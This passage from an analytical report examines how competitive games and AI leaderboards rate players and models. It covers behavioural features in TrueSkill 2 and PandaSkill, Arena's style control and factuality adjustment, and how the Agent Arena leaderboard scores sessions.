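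In *Behavioral Player Rating in Competitive Online Shooter Games*, Dehpanah, Ghori and colleagues (2022) went further and built ratings from several in-game statistics. They report that these ratings predicted finishing orders in four kinds of shooter game more accurately than three mainstream rating systems did. Testing four kinds of game makes it less likely that the gain is specific to one of them. But the study again compared behavioural ratings with results-based ratings, so it doesn't directly measure what behaviour adds to a good record of results. Some gain would also be expected if the statistics included close substitutes for placement.

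### TrueSkill 2

*TrueSkill 2* (Minka, Cleven and Zaykov, 2018) describes Microsoft's successor to TrueSkill, which combines match results with a player's experience, number of kills, tendency to quit, membership of a squad (a group who choose to play together) and skill in other game modes. On past matches of the shooting game *Halo 5*, it predicted results with 68% accuracy, compared with 52% for the original TrueSkill.

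The original system ignores everything that separates one teammate from another in a match. If two strangers win together, TrueSkill raises both ratings even if one did all the work, and it can tell them apart only after they have played with other people. Microsoft gives a formula for the minimum number of games per player needed to put n players in order, when each match has t teams of p players:

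games per player = t × p × log₂(n) / log₂(t!)

The numerator grows with the number of people who need a rating, and log₂(t!) is the most information, in bits, that one finishing order can provide. A match between two teams provides only one bit, however many people take part. With n = 50, the formula reproduces Microsoft's published figures:

| Type of match | Minimum games per player |
|---|---|
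| 16 players, each alone | 3 |
| 2 players, one against one | 12 |
| 2 teams of 4 | 46 |
| 2 teams of 8 | 91 |

The true number of matches can be up to three times as high, partly because the better side doesn't always win. A new player in an eight-against-eight game might therefore need hundreds of matches before a rating based on results alone reflects their skill. TrueSkill 2 uses individual scores to estimate each player's contribution, and Microsoft says this lets it learn a new player's skill much faster.

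*TrueSkill: How Halo 5 Matches Players*, a post on the games site Giant Bomb, describes how the researchers checked what the original ratings missed. They grouped players by a feature and compared each group's actual win rate with the rate TrueSkill predicted. Win rates differed by up to 13% between players with many kills per minute and players with few, but TrueSkill predicted a difference of only 2%. Four-person squads won about 5% more often than predicted, and TrueSkill slightly overrated newcomers. This is a better test than comparing a feature with a rating, because it shows whether the feature adds information that the rating lacks.

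The improvement from 52% to 68% probably overstates how much behavioural data would improve predictions elsewhere. According to the same post, *Halo 5* used TrueSkill to form teams with roughly equal total ratings. TrueSkill's accuracy in such matches should be close to 50% even if its ratings are good, so a system with any other information has an advantage. Microsoft's first TrueSkill paper showed the same effect when Elo and TrueSkill were each tested on the matches that the other rated as most even.

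The new signals also differ in how behavioural they are. Kills describe what a player did in a match, but squad membership describes the conditions of the match, and skill in other modes comes from earlier results in those modes. The published comparison of 68% with 52% covers all the new signals together, so it doesn't measure the contribution of kills alone.

*Score-based Bayesian Skill Learning* (Graepel, 2012) also extended TrueSkill, using the final score and giving separate skills for offence and defence. A score shows how decisive a result was without requiring anyone to decide which actions in the game were good.

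### Rating players by performance

A more radical design updates each player's rating from their performance in a match and ignores whether their team won. Activision uses this approach to arrange matches in its shooter series *Call of Duty*. According to Activision's *The Role of Skill in Matchmaking* (2024), the system compares all the players on a performance measure after each match, regardless of team. A player's skill value changes more when their performance was unlikely given the other players in the match. Activision excludes total time spent playing, which is similar to the feature that did so well among frequent players in the 2021 study.

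Choosing the measure is difficult even in a game where one team wins by killing more opponents. If the measure were total kills, a player with 10 kills and 1 death would score the same as a player with 10 kills and 20 deaths. Dividing kills by deaths fixes this, but players who want easier opponents can lower their ratio by killing themselves. Counting only deaths caused by opponents prevents that, but the ratio can still be the same for someone who played the whole match and someone who joined in the last minute. Activision says it keeps revising its measures for each type of game.

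Activision also has some evidence that its skill values are informative. In early 2024, it relaxed the skill limits in matchmaking for half of its North American players of *Modern Warfare III*. One-sided matches, which it defines as wins by more than 30 points, became more common for players at every level. In all but the top tenth of the skill range, fewer players returned within two weeks. This suggests that the values identify who will dominate a match, but the experiment didn't compare them with values based on wins and losses.

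### PandaSkill

*PandaSkill* (De Bois, Parmentier and colleagues, 2025) presents a rating system for professional players of *League of Legends* and compares behavioural features with ratings. In the game, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and each player has one of five roles. The study used 37,388 professional games played by 4,927 people between September 2019 and September 2024. All the researchers work for PandaScore, a company that supplies esports data and employs odds traders.

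For each role, the researchers trained a model to predict whether a player's team had won from 15 statistics recorded by the end of the game, including kills, gold earned per minute and deaths that brought the team no benefit. The player's performance score, from 0 to 100, is the predicted probability converted to a percentile, so statistics strongly linked to winning count for more. The researchers also allowed each statistic to affect the score in only one direction, so that more kills, for example, could never lower it. Removing this restriction raised the model's accuracy from 90.7% to 91.8%, but some of the patterns it then used made little sense as measures of good play.

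PandaSkill next treats the ten players as if each had played alone. It orders them by performance score and updates their ratings with OpenSkill, an open-source system similar to TrueSkill. In one game between the Korean teams T1 and Hanwha Life Esports, T1 won, but Viper of Hanwha Life had the highest score, and his rating rose by 0.50. Zeus of T1 had the lowest score, and his rating fell by 0.81.

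The researchers then used ratings from before each game to forecast the winner. They fitted the forecasts on a year of games and tested them on the next month, then moved both periods forward a month at a time. Some versions also included a rating for each region, since players from different regions rarely meet.

| Rating method | Information used | All games | Same region | Different regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
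| Moving average | Performance, ignoring opponents | 63.06% | 63.33% | 52.34% |
| OpenSkill | Team results | 65.56% | 65.51% | 67.39% |
| OpenSkill, players ranked singly | Performance | 64.79% | 64.86% | 61.71% |
| OpenSkill with regional ratings | Team results | 65.12% | 65.01% | 69.23% |
| OpenSkill with regional ratings, players ranked singly | Performance | 64.98% | 64.86% | 70.07% |

PandaSkill's ratings predicted games better than the moving average did, but not better than ordinary OpenSkill, although De Bois and colleagues conclude that the ratings outperform existing methods. Over all games, ordinary OpenSkill using only team results was the most accurate method. Using performance instead of results lowered accuracy by 0.77 percentage points without regional ratings and by 0.14 points with them. The researchers say the small drop isn't surprising, because forecasting a winner requires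 only a good rating for the team as a whole.

Performance did slightly better than team results in one comparison, correctly predicting 70.07% of games between regions against 69.23% when both were used with regional ratings. The data included 904 games from the two main international tournaments, and a gain of 0.84 percentage points on that many would be about eight games. Most of the improvement over plain OpenSkill in games between regions came from the regional ratings, which work with results alone.

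The moving average measures performance carefully but ignores the opposition, so it rewards players for excellent statistics against weak opponents. It was 2.5 points worse than plain OpenSkill overall and close to chance on matches between regions. The 2021 battle royale study found the opposite order, with a simple average ahead of the ratings, but it averaged results rather than performance statistics, and nearly every match had a large mixed field.

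The performance models identified the winner of a finished game from its final statistics with 90.7% accuracy, while the best pre-match forecast was 65.6% accurate. The first figure does not measure forecasting accuracy. Gold and kills help a team win, but a winning team also gains more of both, so a game's final statistics are a much better guide to that game than to the next one.

### What PandaSkill improves

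In-game statistics helped more with identifying the better player. In each of five surveys, the researchers gave PandaScore's odds traders 300 pairs of players and asked them to choose the better player in each pair. Ratings based on performance agreed with the traders noticeably more often than ratings based on team results. The version with regional ratings agreed with the majority on 80.6% of all pairs and on 89.0% of those where the traders were unanimous.

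Team results are a poor way to answer this question. If five people with the same starting ratings play every match together, a results-based system will always give all five the same rating. Only their individual play, or their results after one of them changes teams, can tell them apart. An employer choosing one player to hire would learn something from PandaSkill that isn't in the team's record.

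The traders are not an independent standard, though. They follow the same games and probably look at many of the same statistics, so both they and PandaSkill may overrate players with impressive statistics. The traders were also unanimous on only 60% of pairs. A stricter test would compare how teams perform before and after they exchange players, because it would check the ratings against match results.

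### When behaviour adds to results

These studies suggest that behaviour is most useful when results contain little information about the individual. A newcomer has few or no results, but starts producing behavioural data in the first match. *Rapid Skill Capture in a First-Person Shooter* (2014) used features of players' input to predict their skill, with TrueSkill as a benchmark. *Skill Issues* (2024), an analysis of rating systems for the shooter *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*, reports that new players were hard to incorporate and worsened the systems' performance.

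How quickly this advantage fades depends on the type of match. In the 2020 battle royale data, TrueSkill's NDCG for the best players rose from 45% to 80% after one game, since a finishing order among 100 people contains thousands of pairwise results. By Microsoft's formula, TrueSkill needs at least 91 games to identify a player's skill in matches between two teams of eight. Features therefore have much more time to help in these team matches than in battle royale games.

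A long record of results also becomes less useful if a player has improved since most of those matches, and recent behaviour may show the improvement sooner. TrueSkill 2 accounts for changes in skill by modelling players as getting better as they play more and worse while they are away.

### From players to AI models

A large AI leaderboard lacks most of these conditions. A battle has one model on each side, so the result doesn't depend on teammates. A released model normally keeps the same weights, and the leading models have thousands of votes each.

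There is also a mathematical reason why a model's average behaviour can't improve a rating that already has plenty of votes. Suppose f is a fixed property of each model, such as its average answer length or its rate of tool errors. Adding it to the Bradley–Terry model gives

log-odds of A beating B = (u_A − u_B) + γ(f_A − f_B)

which is the same as

(u_A + γf_A) − (u_B + γf_B)

For any value of γ, the fit can adjust the strengths to give the same predictions. The strength already includes whatever effect the property has on a model's chance of winning. The check that revealed TrueSkill's errors on kills per minute would show no errors here either, because a Bradley–Terry fit makes each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins, so the predicted and actual totals also match for any group of models.

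A fixed property can still help while a model's strength is uncertain. If behavioural data predicted a new model's rating to within 60 points at 95% confidence, the forecast would be as precise as about 130 votes, by the earlier rule of 680/√n points. It would help noticeably on the first day, but hardly at all once the model had thousands of votes. On a leaderboard for a less common language, a model might have 200 votes and a margin of 48 points, which the forecast would reduce to about 37 when combined with the votes.

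Behaviour can also help predict results if it varies from one battle to the next. A model's answers vary in length, so its strength rating doesn't account for the length of a particular answer. But a prediction that uses that length can't be made before the battle.

There seems to be no published comparison of behavioural features and ratings for AI models like the one Dehpanah and colleagues ran for games. Researchers could run one with Arena's battles. They would calculate each model's rating and average behaviour from the same past battles, then forecast later battles from the rating alone, the features alone and both together. They would compare the log loss of the three forecasts separately for new and established models. Tang and colleagues' log loss of 0.6607 for Elo on Arena votes is a rough benchmark.

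Such a contest could easily repeat the problems of the 2021 study. A model's average past win rate would probably predict well, but it measures results, as rank ratio does. The number of battles a model has been in might also predict its wins, because Arena has said that it shows the best models more often. That link would reflect the site's sampling decisions rather than how the model answers. A complaint from the user just before the vote would be more like survival time, since it comes from the same interaction as the result and may already reveal it.

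Even success in predicting arena votes for AI models would be weaker evidence for a behavioural feature than success in predicting players' wins. The rules of a game define winning, so a feature that predicts wins better is a better guide to skill at that game. Arena voters can prefer a wrong answer, so a feature that exposes their mistakes might predict votes badly and still be a good guide to a model's usefulness.

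## Correcting votes for style and factual accuracy

Voters tend to prefer longer answers. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people compared assistants that ten AI agents had trained from the same base model, and the longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes a rival leaderboard, measured length in tokens (short chunks of text, often a word each). Answers won 67% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens longer than the competing answer and 20% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens shorter.

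A leaderboard can adjust its ratings for length and formatting, or it can check directly whether the answers are true. Arena offers both corrections.

### Style control

In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control, which adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry regression:

log-odds of A beating B = (u_A − u_B) + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃ + β₄z₄

As before, u is a model's strength. Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature: length in tokens, or the number of headers, bold passages or lists. The last three are markdown, simple marks that a chat site displays as formatting. The fit estimates the strengths and the four β coefficients together from the same votes.

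A gap of 20 tokens is obvious between answers of 20 and 40 tokens but trivial between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS therefore divides each difference by the total for both answers:

(f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)

This gives 0.33 for the short pair and 0.02 for the long one. Dividing by the standard deviation over all battles then puts the four features on a common scale.

LMSYS's coefficient for length was 0.249. This means that between two equally strong models, the one whose answer is one standard deviation longer should win 56% of the time, as if it had a 43-point lead. Huang and colleagues estimated the same four coefficients in two rounds of voting, with 795 and 1,096 votes.

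| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

The RSI Arena estimates have wide margins of error, and the features are correlated because longer answers usually contain more formatting. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. A single coefficient is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a model added more lists. Arena (2025) reports that the coefficients on Arena itself, which has far more votes, have been fairly stable over time.

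### A long-winded model

Suppose model A usually answers in 600 tokens and model B in 200. The normalised difference is 400/800, or 0.5. If the standard deviation over all battles is 0.4, z is 1.25. Multiplying z by LMSYS's coefficient gives a length term of 0.311, or 54 rating points.

A wins 55% of its battles with B, so an ordinary fit puts it 35 points ahead. Style control attributes 54 points to length, which leaves A 19 points behind. The adjusted fit predicts that A would win 47% of battles in which both answers were equally long.

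In the first round of RSI Arena, style control lowered the rating of NVIDIA Instruct, a professionally trained version of the same base model, by 88 points. The assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a median answer of only 61 tokens. Style control raised its rating by 91 points, but it still came last.

### Models that rose and fell

LMSYS introduced style control partly because people questioned why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. The table shows some of the changes in rank in 2024, for all prompts and for a subset of hard ones.

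| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Markdown sometimes affected a model's rank more than length did. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th when LMSYS controlled only for length, but to 8th when it controlled only for markdown.

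In 2025, Arena tested a version that also controlled for emoji and tone. An AI model classified each chatbot's tone from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.7 rose.

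Arena's leaderboard has applied style control by default since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues, and Arena's changelog is consistent with this. In August 2025, Arena announced that its search leaderboard would instead default to ordinary Bradley–Terry, because style affected votes differently there. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. The late-2026 text scores given earlier presumably use the default, which is style control. If so, the gaps between them predict votes only between answers of similar style.

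Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, also turns style control on by default. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) report in *What Wins a Vote?* that in July 2026 the control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. This result doesn't prove that the correction works, even if it agrees with a reader's existing belief that GPT-5.3 is the better model.

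### The factuality adjustment

On 14 July 2026, Arena launched a second correction, which measures whether the claims in an answer are true. Arena takes a random sample of battles, extracts the claims from each answer, and keeps those that can be checked on the web. AI search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true, and Arena calibrates these estimates against verified annotations. By launch, Arena had labelled over 2 million claims from about 170,000 battles. In text battles, about 87% of the claims were true.

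Each sampled battle then gets a factuality result between 0 and 1:

result for A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t_A − t_B)/τ))

Here t is the average probability that an answer's claims are true, and τ is a constant that makes these results vary about as much as human votes do. Arena fits one set of ratings to both kinds of result by minimising

(1 − w) × (log loss on votes) + w × (log loss on factuality results)

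plus a small penalty on large ratings. The default weight w is 25%.

Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, but its average factuality result is 0.40. If each log loss is an average over its battles, the combined fit gives A a score of 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40, or 55%, which cuts its lead from 70 points to 35. Small differences in accuracy can also reorder the top of the list. If voters were evenly split between two models, an average factuality result of 0.55 would put the more accurate one about 9 points ahead, more than the first-placed model's lead on Arena's text leaderboard in late November 2026.

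With this adjustment, OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok models generally rose or stayed level, while Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Votes and factuality were only weakly correlated, so the factuality results add information that the votes mostly lack. The adjustment is optional, and its weight is well below 100% because, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), an answer with a lot of information, 90% of it true, is usually more useful than a nearly empty answer with no errors.

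The scoring rules also favour caution. If only one answer contains checkable claims, it ties when they are true on the whole and loses when they are false. A model that gives answers with no checkable claims therefore can't lose on factuality, and only the votes penalise it for being unhelpful.

Another weakness of averaging over claims is that it rewards padding. An answer with one true claim and one false one scores about 50%, but adding eight obvious truths raises the score to about 90% without removing the false claim. Averaging also counts a harmless slip in a date as much as a wrong dose of medicine. Weighting claims by how much they matter to the user's question would address both problems, but someone would have to judge their importance.

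Despite these flaws, the factuality adjustment has an advantage over style control. Arena is concerned that good presentation can hide errors, and this adjustment checks for errors directly, so it does not penalise a long answer for its length if its claims are true.

### Padding or content

LMSYS acknowledged in 2024 that correcting for length can also remove credit for completeness. It gave the example of a worked explanation, which makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

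The votes alone can't show how much credit to remove. If long answers beat short ones 56% of the time between equally strong models, the regression returns the same coefficient whether voters were responding to padding, useful content or both. In the example of A and B, removing the full 54 points puts A 19 points behind. If half of the effect came from useful content, the right correction would be 27 points, and A would still lead by 8.

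Constant styles make the problem worse. The previous section showed that a fixed property of each model disappears into its strength, so the votes can't determine its coefficient. The same is nearly true here. If every model always wrote answers of its own usual length, LMSYS's normalised difference would equal

tanh((ln L_A − ln L_B)/2)

where L is a model's answer length. For moderate gaps, this is almost a straight line in the difference between two fixed numbers. The fit would still produce a coefficient, but it would depend on the slight bend in the curve.

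In practice, the length coefficient comes mainly from battles in which a model wrote a longer or shorter answer than it usually does. Style control then applies that coefficient to differences in the models' usual lengths, which may not have the same effect. A normally brief model may write a long answer because there is more to say, while another model may write long answers to everything.

Zilinskas and colleagues analysed about 127,000 French votes on 116 models and found that much of the link between bold text and winning comes from differences between models. When the regression ignored which model wrote each answer, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 29% higher odds of winning. Accounting for the models' strengths reduced this to 11%.

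Their data also contain hints that voters reward style when it is useful. One standard deviation more length went with 45% higher odds of winning among shorter answers but only 6% among longer ones, which makes sense if extra sentences usually add content to a short answer and repeat it in a long one. Code blocks went with 13% higher odds on coding requests and 6% lower odds on writing requests, though simple keyword rules assigned these task labels, so this comparison is rough. But if formatting is more useful for some tasks than others, a single coefficient for all prompts will remove too much credit on some and too little on others.

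Before the second round of RSI Arena, each agent received the votes on its own assistant and had three days to improve it. The agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lengthened its assistant's median answer from 61 to 508 tokens. The assistant's gap to NVIDIA Instruct then shrank from 207 points to 35, even with style control on. This suggests that either the extra words added substance or style control did not fully correct for length.

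The longer answers may have contained more useful information, or the correction may have been too weak for very short answers. The agent had also retrained the assistant, which could have improved it in other ways. Another agent's assistant gained 98 points with almost no change in length.

### Experiments on style alone

An experiment could separate the effect of style from that of content. A site could remove only the bold from an answer, then show the original to a random half of voters and the edited version to the rest, each against the same rival answer. Because the words are identical and voters are assigned at random, a reliable difference in win rates must come from the formatting.

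Zilinskas and colleagues estimate an 11% effect for bold text. An effect that large would raise the win rate in an even contest from 50% to 52.6%. Measuring it with a 95% margin of error no larger than the effect would take about 2,800 votes on each version, a tiny fraction of the total for a site with more than 9 million votes.

LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials of length and markdown. Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such experiments in September 2026. No one seems to have published a trial on a public arena that varies style while keeping the content fixed.

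Such a trial could also test coefficients that look implausible. Scale AI found that answers that took longer to load won more often, after accounting for the model, length and markdown. It suspects that users take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but an unmeasured difference between the answers could also explain the pattern. A site could test whether the delay itself wins votes by delaying some answers at random.

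Length is harder to test than bold text or loading time because shortening an answer nearly always removes something, and people may disagree about whether it mattered. Lengthening an answer is easier. Researchers can add sentences that repeat what it already says, then ask independent readers to confirm that the additions contribute nothing new. If the padded version wins more votes, voters are rewarding length for its own sake. The result would give an estimate of how much to correct for length, though it wouldn't show that all long answers are padded.

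Even if formatting were proven to affect votes, that would not settle whether to correct for the effect. Headings and bold text can help readers find what they need. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, which found that such signals improved people's memory of learning materials and ability to apply what they had learned. The participants were not choosing between chatbots, but the result suggests that formatting can have real value.

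A better experiment would therefore vary both style and correctness, and measure how quickly readers find the right information and how many mistakes they make with it. Formatting is useful if it improves either measure, but misleading if it makes voters more likely to choose a wrong answer over a correct one. It could be useful on some kinds of prompt and misleading on others, in which case a leaderboard should correct for it only where it misleads.

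### Effects on prediction

Style control makes ratings worse at forecasting ordinary votes. In the earlier example, A wins 55% of its battles with B because its answers are long. A forecast of 55% has an expected log loss of 0.688. The style-controlled ratings alone give a forecast of 47%, with an expected log loss of 0.700, which is worse than a coin toss. This is because they estimate how the two models would do if their answers were equally long.

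A forecast that also uses the finished answers can add the style terms back in, and may then do better than an ordinary rating. The gain from extra terms seems small. Zilinskas and colleagues classified 63.5% of votes correctly with formatting terms included in their regression, and 64.2% after adding length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. They measured accuracy on the votes they used to fit the regression, so the gain on held-out votes could be even smaller.

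Closer agreement with measures that don't depend on votes is a more relevant test of the correction than better predictions, which would not justify it. Zilinskas and colleagues compared three versions of the French ranking with several capability benchmarks. The broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, included 38 of the ranked models. Its rank correlation with the French ranking was 0.72 before any correction, 0.70 after correcting for formatting and 0.64 after correcting for all the measured features. Huang and colleagues found almost no change among their ten assistants, with correlations of 0.73 before style control and 0.72 after it.

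These results don't support the idea that style control brings a ranking closer to capability, but they don't rule it out. The differences in the French study are within their margins of error, and the Epoch comparison didn't include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, which both moved a long way on the live leaderboard. Benchmarks also tend to score only the final answer, not how well a model explains it, so they can't show whether style control has removed credit for clear explanations.

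Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the corrected and uncorrected rankings side by side. If a model's rank differs by 30 places between the two, much of its position is due to presentation or something correlated with it, and a reader can look at the model's answers to judge which. Style control also has a practical benefit unrelated to capability. A leaderboard that rewards length encourages companies to train their models to write more, and even an imperfect correction reduces that incentive.

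## Ranking agents by what happens in their sessions

Arena's leaderboard for agents ranks models by what happens in their sessions, such as whether users approve the result and how the model recovers from its own errors. Unlike style control and the factuality adjustment, it does not start from votes between two answers.

Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) dates Agent Mode to 4 June 2026. In this mode, people give jobs to agents that can use tools such as web search and a command line. The Agent Arena leaderboard appeared the same month. Battles are poorly suited to this kind of work. A session can run for hundreds of turns, and each user message depends on what the agent just did, so two agents on the same job would soon need different instructions. Arena therefore gives each user one agent and compares models across sessions.

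### From a session to a score

When a user starts a session, Arena randomly picks a model to be the orchestrator, the main model that decides which tools to call. The site doesn't reveal the model's name, even after the user gives feedback. Because the choice doesn't depend on the user or the task, every model gets much the same mix of users and tasks over thousands of sessions. Any difference between two models' average results must then come from the models or from chance.

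Arena next searches each trace, the full record of a session, for signals. A signal gives session i an outcome Y_i, such as 1 if the user approved the work and 0 if not. The model's score on that signal is a treatment effect:

effect of model t = (average Y with model t) − (average Y over all models)

The average over all models counts each model equally, however many sessions it had. To achieve this, Arena gives each session the weight

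w_i = q(T_i) / p_i(T_i)

where T_i is the model in session i, p_i is the probability with which Arena drew it, and q is 1 divided by the number of models. On a list of three, each session of a model that Arena draws half the time has a weight of 2/3, and each session of a model it draws a quarter of the time has a weight of 4/3. Additional weights fade with time, so that recent sessions count more.

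Finally, Arena takes the equally weighted average of a model's effects on all the signals and calls it "net improvement". A score of +5% means that, averaged over the signals, the model's results are about five percentage points better than the average model's.

Arena could use the same formula to measure the effect of other parts of an agent, such as its instructions or tools, by choosing them at random in each session, but at launch it varied only the orchestrator. The scores therefore apply to models running in Arena's own harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. In a separate test of 21 combinations of models and harnesses, Arena found that the harness could change costs significantly even when success rates were similar.

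### The signals

Arena launched with five signals and has used four since 18 November 2026. Bash, which appears in two of the signals' names, is a program that runs typed commands.

| Signal at launch | How Arena scored it in June | Status in November |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for a task | Renamed task completion |
| Praise vs complaint | A success if explicit praise outnumbers explicit complaints | Unchanged |
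| Steerability | A success if the user accepts the agent's fix after a correction | Looser definition |
| Bash recovery | Commands needed to get one working after an error the model caused, with a penalty for giving up | Renamed bash reliability |
| Tool hallucination | A failure if the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist | Dropped |

A fix now counts as a success for steerability if the user accepts it, builds on it or redirects the agent. The user may redirect the agent because the fix worked and they have moved on, or because they have given up on the original request.

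Arena defines bash reliability in two ways on its help page. One passage describes which commands count as failures, such as those with a mistyped option, which suggests a failure rate. Another describes how few retries the model needs after a failure. These measures can rank models in opposite orders. For example, an agent that fails on 1% of its commands and then needs four retries ranks above one that fails on 10% and needs a single retry if the measure is failure rate, but below it if the measure is retries.

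Task completion, praise and steerability all depend on users' reactions, while the bash and tool signals come from the agent's environment. Arena raised the share of the score that depends on users from three-fifths to three-quarters when it dropped tool hallucination. It had warned at launch that it would retire signals that lost their relevance, and tool hallucination may have stopped distinguishing between models if they now rarely invent tools. Arena also records when users download an agent's files, which happened over 50,000 times in one week, but it doesn't count downloads in the score.

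### Three models and a newcomer

Suppose a leaderboard has three models and uses only task completion and steerability.

| Model | Task completion | Effect | Steerability | Effect | Net improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | +10 | 52% | −4 | +3 |
| B | 60% | 0 | 66% | +10 | +5 |
| C | 50% | −10 | 50% | −6 | −8 |
| Average | 60% | | 56% | | |

B ranks first, although users approve A's work more often. If task completion made up more than 58% of the score instead of half, A would rank first.

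Now model D joins, with 80% for task completion and 60% for steerability. The averages rise to 65% and 57%, and the scores become +9 for D, +2 for B, 0 for A and −11 for C. The three older models each lose 3 points and keep their order. In general, a newcomer that would have scored s against the old average of n models lowers every other score by s/(n + 1). The average cancels out of the gap between any two models, so adding a third can't reverse their order, although it can with a Borda score.

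The method can't produce cycles either, because each model has a single average on each signal, and averages can always be ranked. But nobody is asked to compare two agents, so if people who tried both A and B would mostly prefer A, these scores would not show it.

Arena tells users that rankings can shift when a new model joins. A newcomer can indeed change the other models' scores, and a strong one pushes every model below it down one place. But by Arena's formula, it can't change the order of the existing models. Arena also likens the shift to chess getting harder when a smarter competitor enters, which is misleading because models on this leaderboard never play each other.

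The published order has nevertheless changed. In June, GPT 5.5 (High) scored +10.7%, ahead of the two entries for Claude Opus 4.7 at +9.5% and +7.0%. In a table from Arena (2026) dated 13 August, Claude Opus 4.7 (High) had +8.17% and GPT 5.5 (High) had +7.73%. The swap could have come from new sessions, the fading weight of old ones or a change in how Arena scores the signals, but not from new models alone.

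A new model could change the order of existing models if Arena rescaled its signals. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), a version of the leaderboard for programming work, shows scores in points, such as 1,487, instead of percentages. If the conversion divides each signal by its spread across models, a new model that does very badly on one signal widens that spread and so reduces the signal's influence. Under such a rule, B would lead A with the numbers in the table, but A would lead B if a model with 60% for task completion and 30% for steerability joined.

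### Data and recent scores

In one week around the launch, Agent Mode handled 128,244 sessions containing 160,480 tasks. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5% of tasks. About three-quarters of sessions used at least one tool, and 41% ran bash. The first leaderboard listed 18 models, from GPT 5.5 (High) at +10.7% to Grok 4.3 at −25.1%. Those 18 scores average −0.4%, close to the zero the formula requires. Unlisted models in the experiment could explain the difference.

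By 13 August, the leaderboard had 49 models and 1,793,983 sessions. The top three models, all Claude models, scored 12.19%, 12.01% and 11.95%. If the models had shared the sessions equally and every session had provided a yes-or-no signal, each model's average on that signal would have had a margin of error of about half a point. Averaging several signals narrows the margin, but the fading weights and the signals missing from many sessions widen it. The order of the top three was therefore largely due to chance.

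In October, Arena gave Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) a score of +20.35%, at a median cost of $6.17 per task. GPT-6 Astra (Max) scored +15.15% at $4.12, and GPT-6.1 Sol (Max) scored +13.72% at $0.75. These scores can't be compared directly with June's because the average model had changed since then.

The *Coding Index* of 22 November covers 69 models and 1,064,228 sessions. Its top six were:

| Model | Index | Task completion | Median cost per task | Median time per task |
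|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,487 | 1,338 | $33.11 | 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1,380 | 1,334 | $8.60 | 26.4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) | 1,329 | 1,346 | $8.38 | – |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1,327 | 1,303 | $4.55 | 13.2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1,315 | 1,276 | $4.71 | 9.1 minutes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 1,313 | 1,277 | $5.53 | 19.1 minutes |

The index does not include cost or time. A user who pays per task may well prefer the second model, which costs about a quarter as much as the first.

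### What single sessions lose

In a battle, the difficulty of the prompt affects both models equally. In Agent Arena, one model may get an easy job and another a hard one, and only a large number of sessions evens this out. Distinguishing a model with a 62% approval rate from one with 60% takes about 4,600 rated sessions for each. Agent Mode has enough traffic to make that feasible overall, but reaching that number is harder for a single language or type of work.

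Random assignment also balances the jobs only among models that were available at the same time. On 26 August, Arena let users connect their code repositories to Agent Mode, and on 27 October their email and calendars. Suppose these changes made jobs harder and lowered every model's completion rate from 65% to 60%. An older model with half its weight on sessions from before the changes would average 62.5%, while an equally good model added afterwards would average 60%. The fading weights reduce this bias, and comparing two models only on days when both were available would remove it.

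### Which sessions count

Random assignment makes two models' sessions comparable overall, but not within a subset if the models influence which sessions fall into it. Steerability has this problem because it uses only sessions in which the user corrected the agent, and a good agent needs fewer corrections.

Suppose models A and B each handle 1,000 sessions with the same mix of jobs. Both make a mistake on the same 100 hard jobs, and B also makes mistakes on 200 easy ones. Users correct every mistake. Either model can fix half of the mistakes on hard jobs and 90% of those on easy jobs.

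| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on hard jobs | 100 (50 fixed) | 100 (50 fixed) |
| Mistakes on easy jobs | 0 | 200 (180 fixed) |
| Steerability | 50% | 77% |
| Sessions left with a mistake | 50 | 70 |

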